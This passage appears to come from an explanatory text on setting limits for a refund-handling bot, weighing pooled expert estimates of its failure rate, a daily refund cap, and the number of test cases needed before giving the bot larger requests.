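If the failure rate is between 1% and 10%, the best choice is to let the bot decide small requests and leave large ones to staff. The three experts' combined estimates give a 63% chance that the rate is in that range with equal weights, and 80% with Cooke's. The shop therefore doesn't need to know whether the rate is 3% or 6%, which supports the critics of precise numbers. But it still needs a rough estimate, because the best choice changes below 1% and above 10%. The default of 0.1 doesn't help the shop decide who should handle small requests, because at that rate the bot would exactly break even on them.

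A limit on the bot's refunds protects the shop if any of these estimates is wrong. If 500 people learned a trick that gets an undeserved $40 refund, the shop could lose $20,000. If the payment software capped the bot's refunds at $200 a day, the shop could lose at most $200 before staff looked at the problem the next morning.

The $100 boundary between the bot and the staff implies a failure probability, at least for a shop that cares only about average cost. The bot should decide a request if its failure rate times the amount is less than $4, so a $100 boundary is right if the failure rate is 4%. The engineer's best guess of 1% would put the boundary at $400, and the lawyer's 10% would put it at $40. Once the shop states the 4%, the experts can argue about it. But the shop may have chosen $100 because a larger loss would be painful, or because it is a round number, and then the boundary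 is little evidence of what anyone believes the failure rate to be.

Lohn's questions are most useful for the large requests. Suppose an expert is 5% certain that the bot's failure rate on them is below 1% and 25% certain that it isn't, with the remaining 70% left as "don't know". The Belief is 5%, the Plausibility is 75%, and the probability is 17%. All three figures are consistent with keeping staff in charge for now, but the wide gap between the first two suggests that a test would be worthwhile. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% requires 299 requests without a mistake, or 15 months at 20 large requests a month. The shop could get an answer much sooner by testing the bot on old requests whose correct outcomes are already known.
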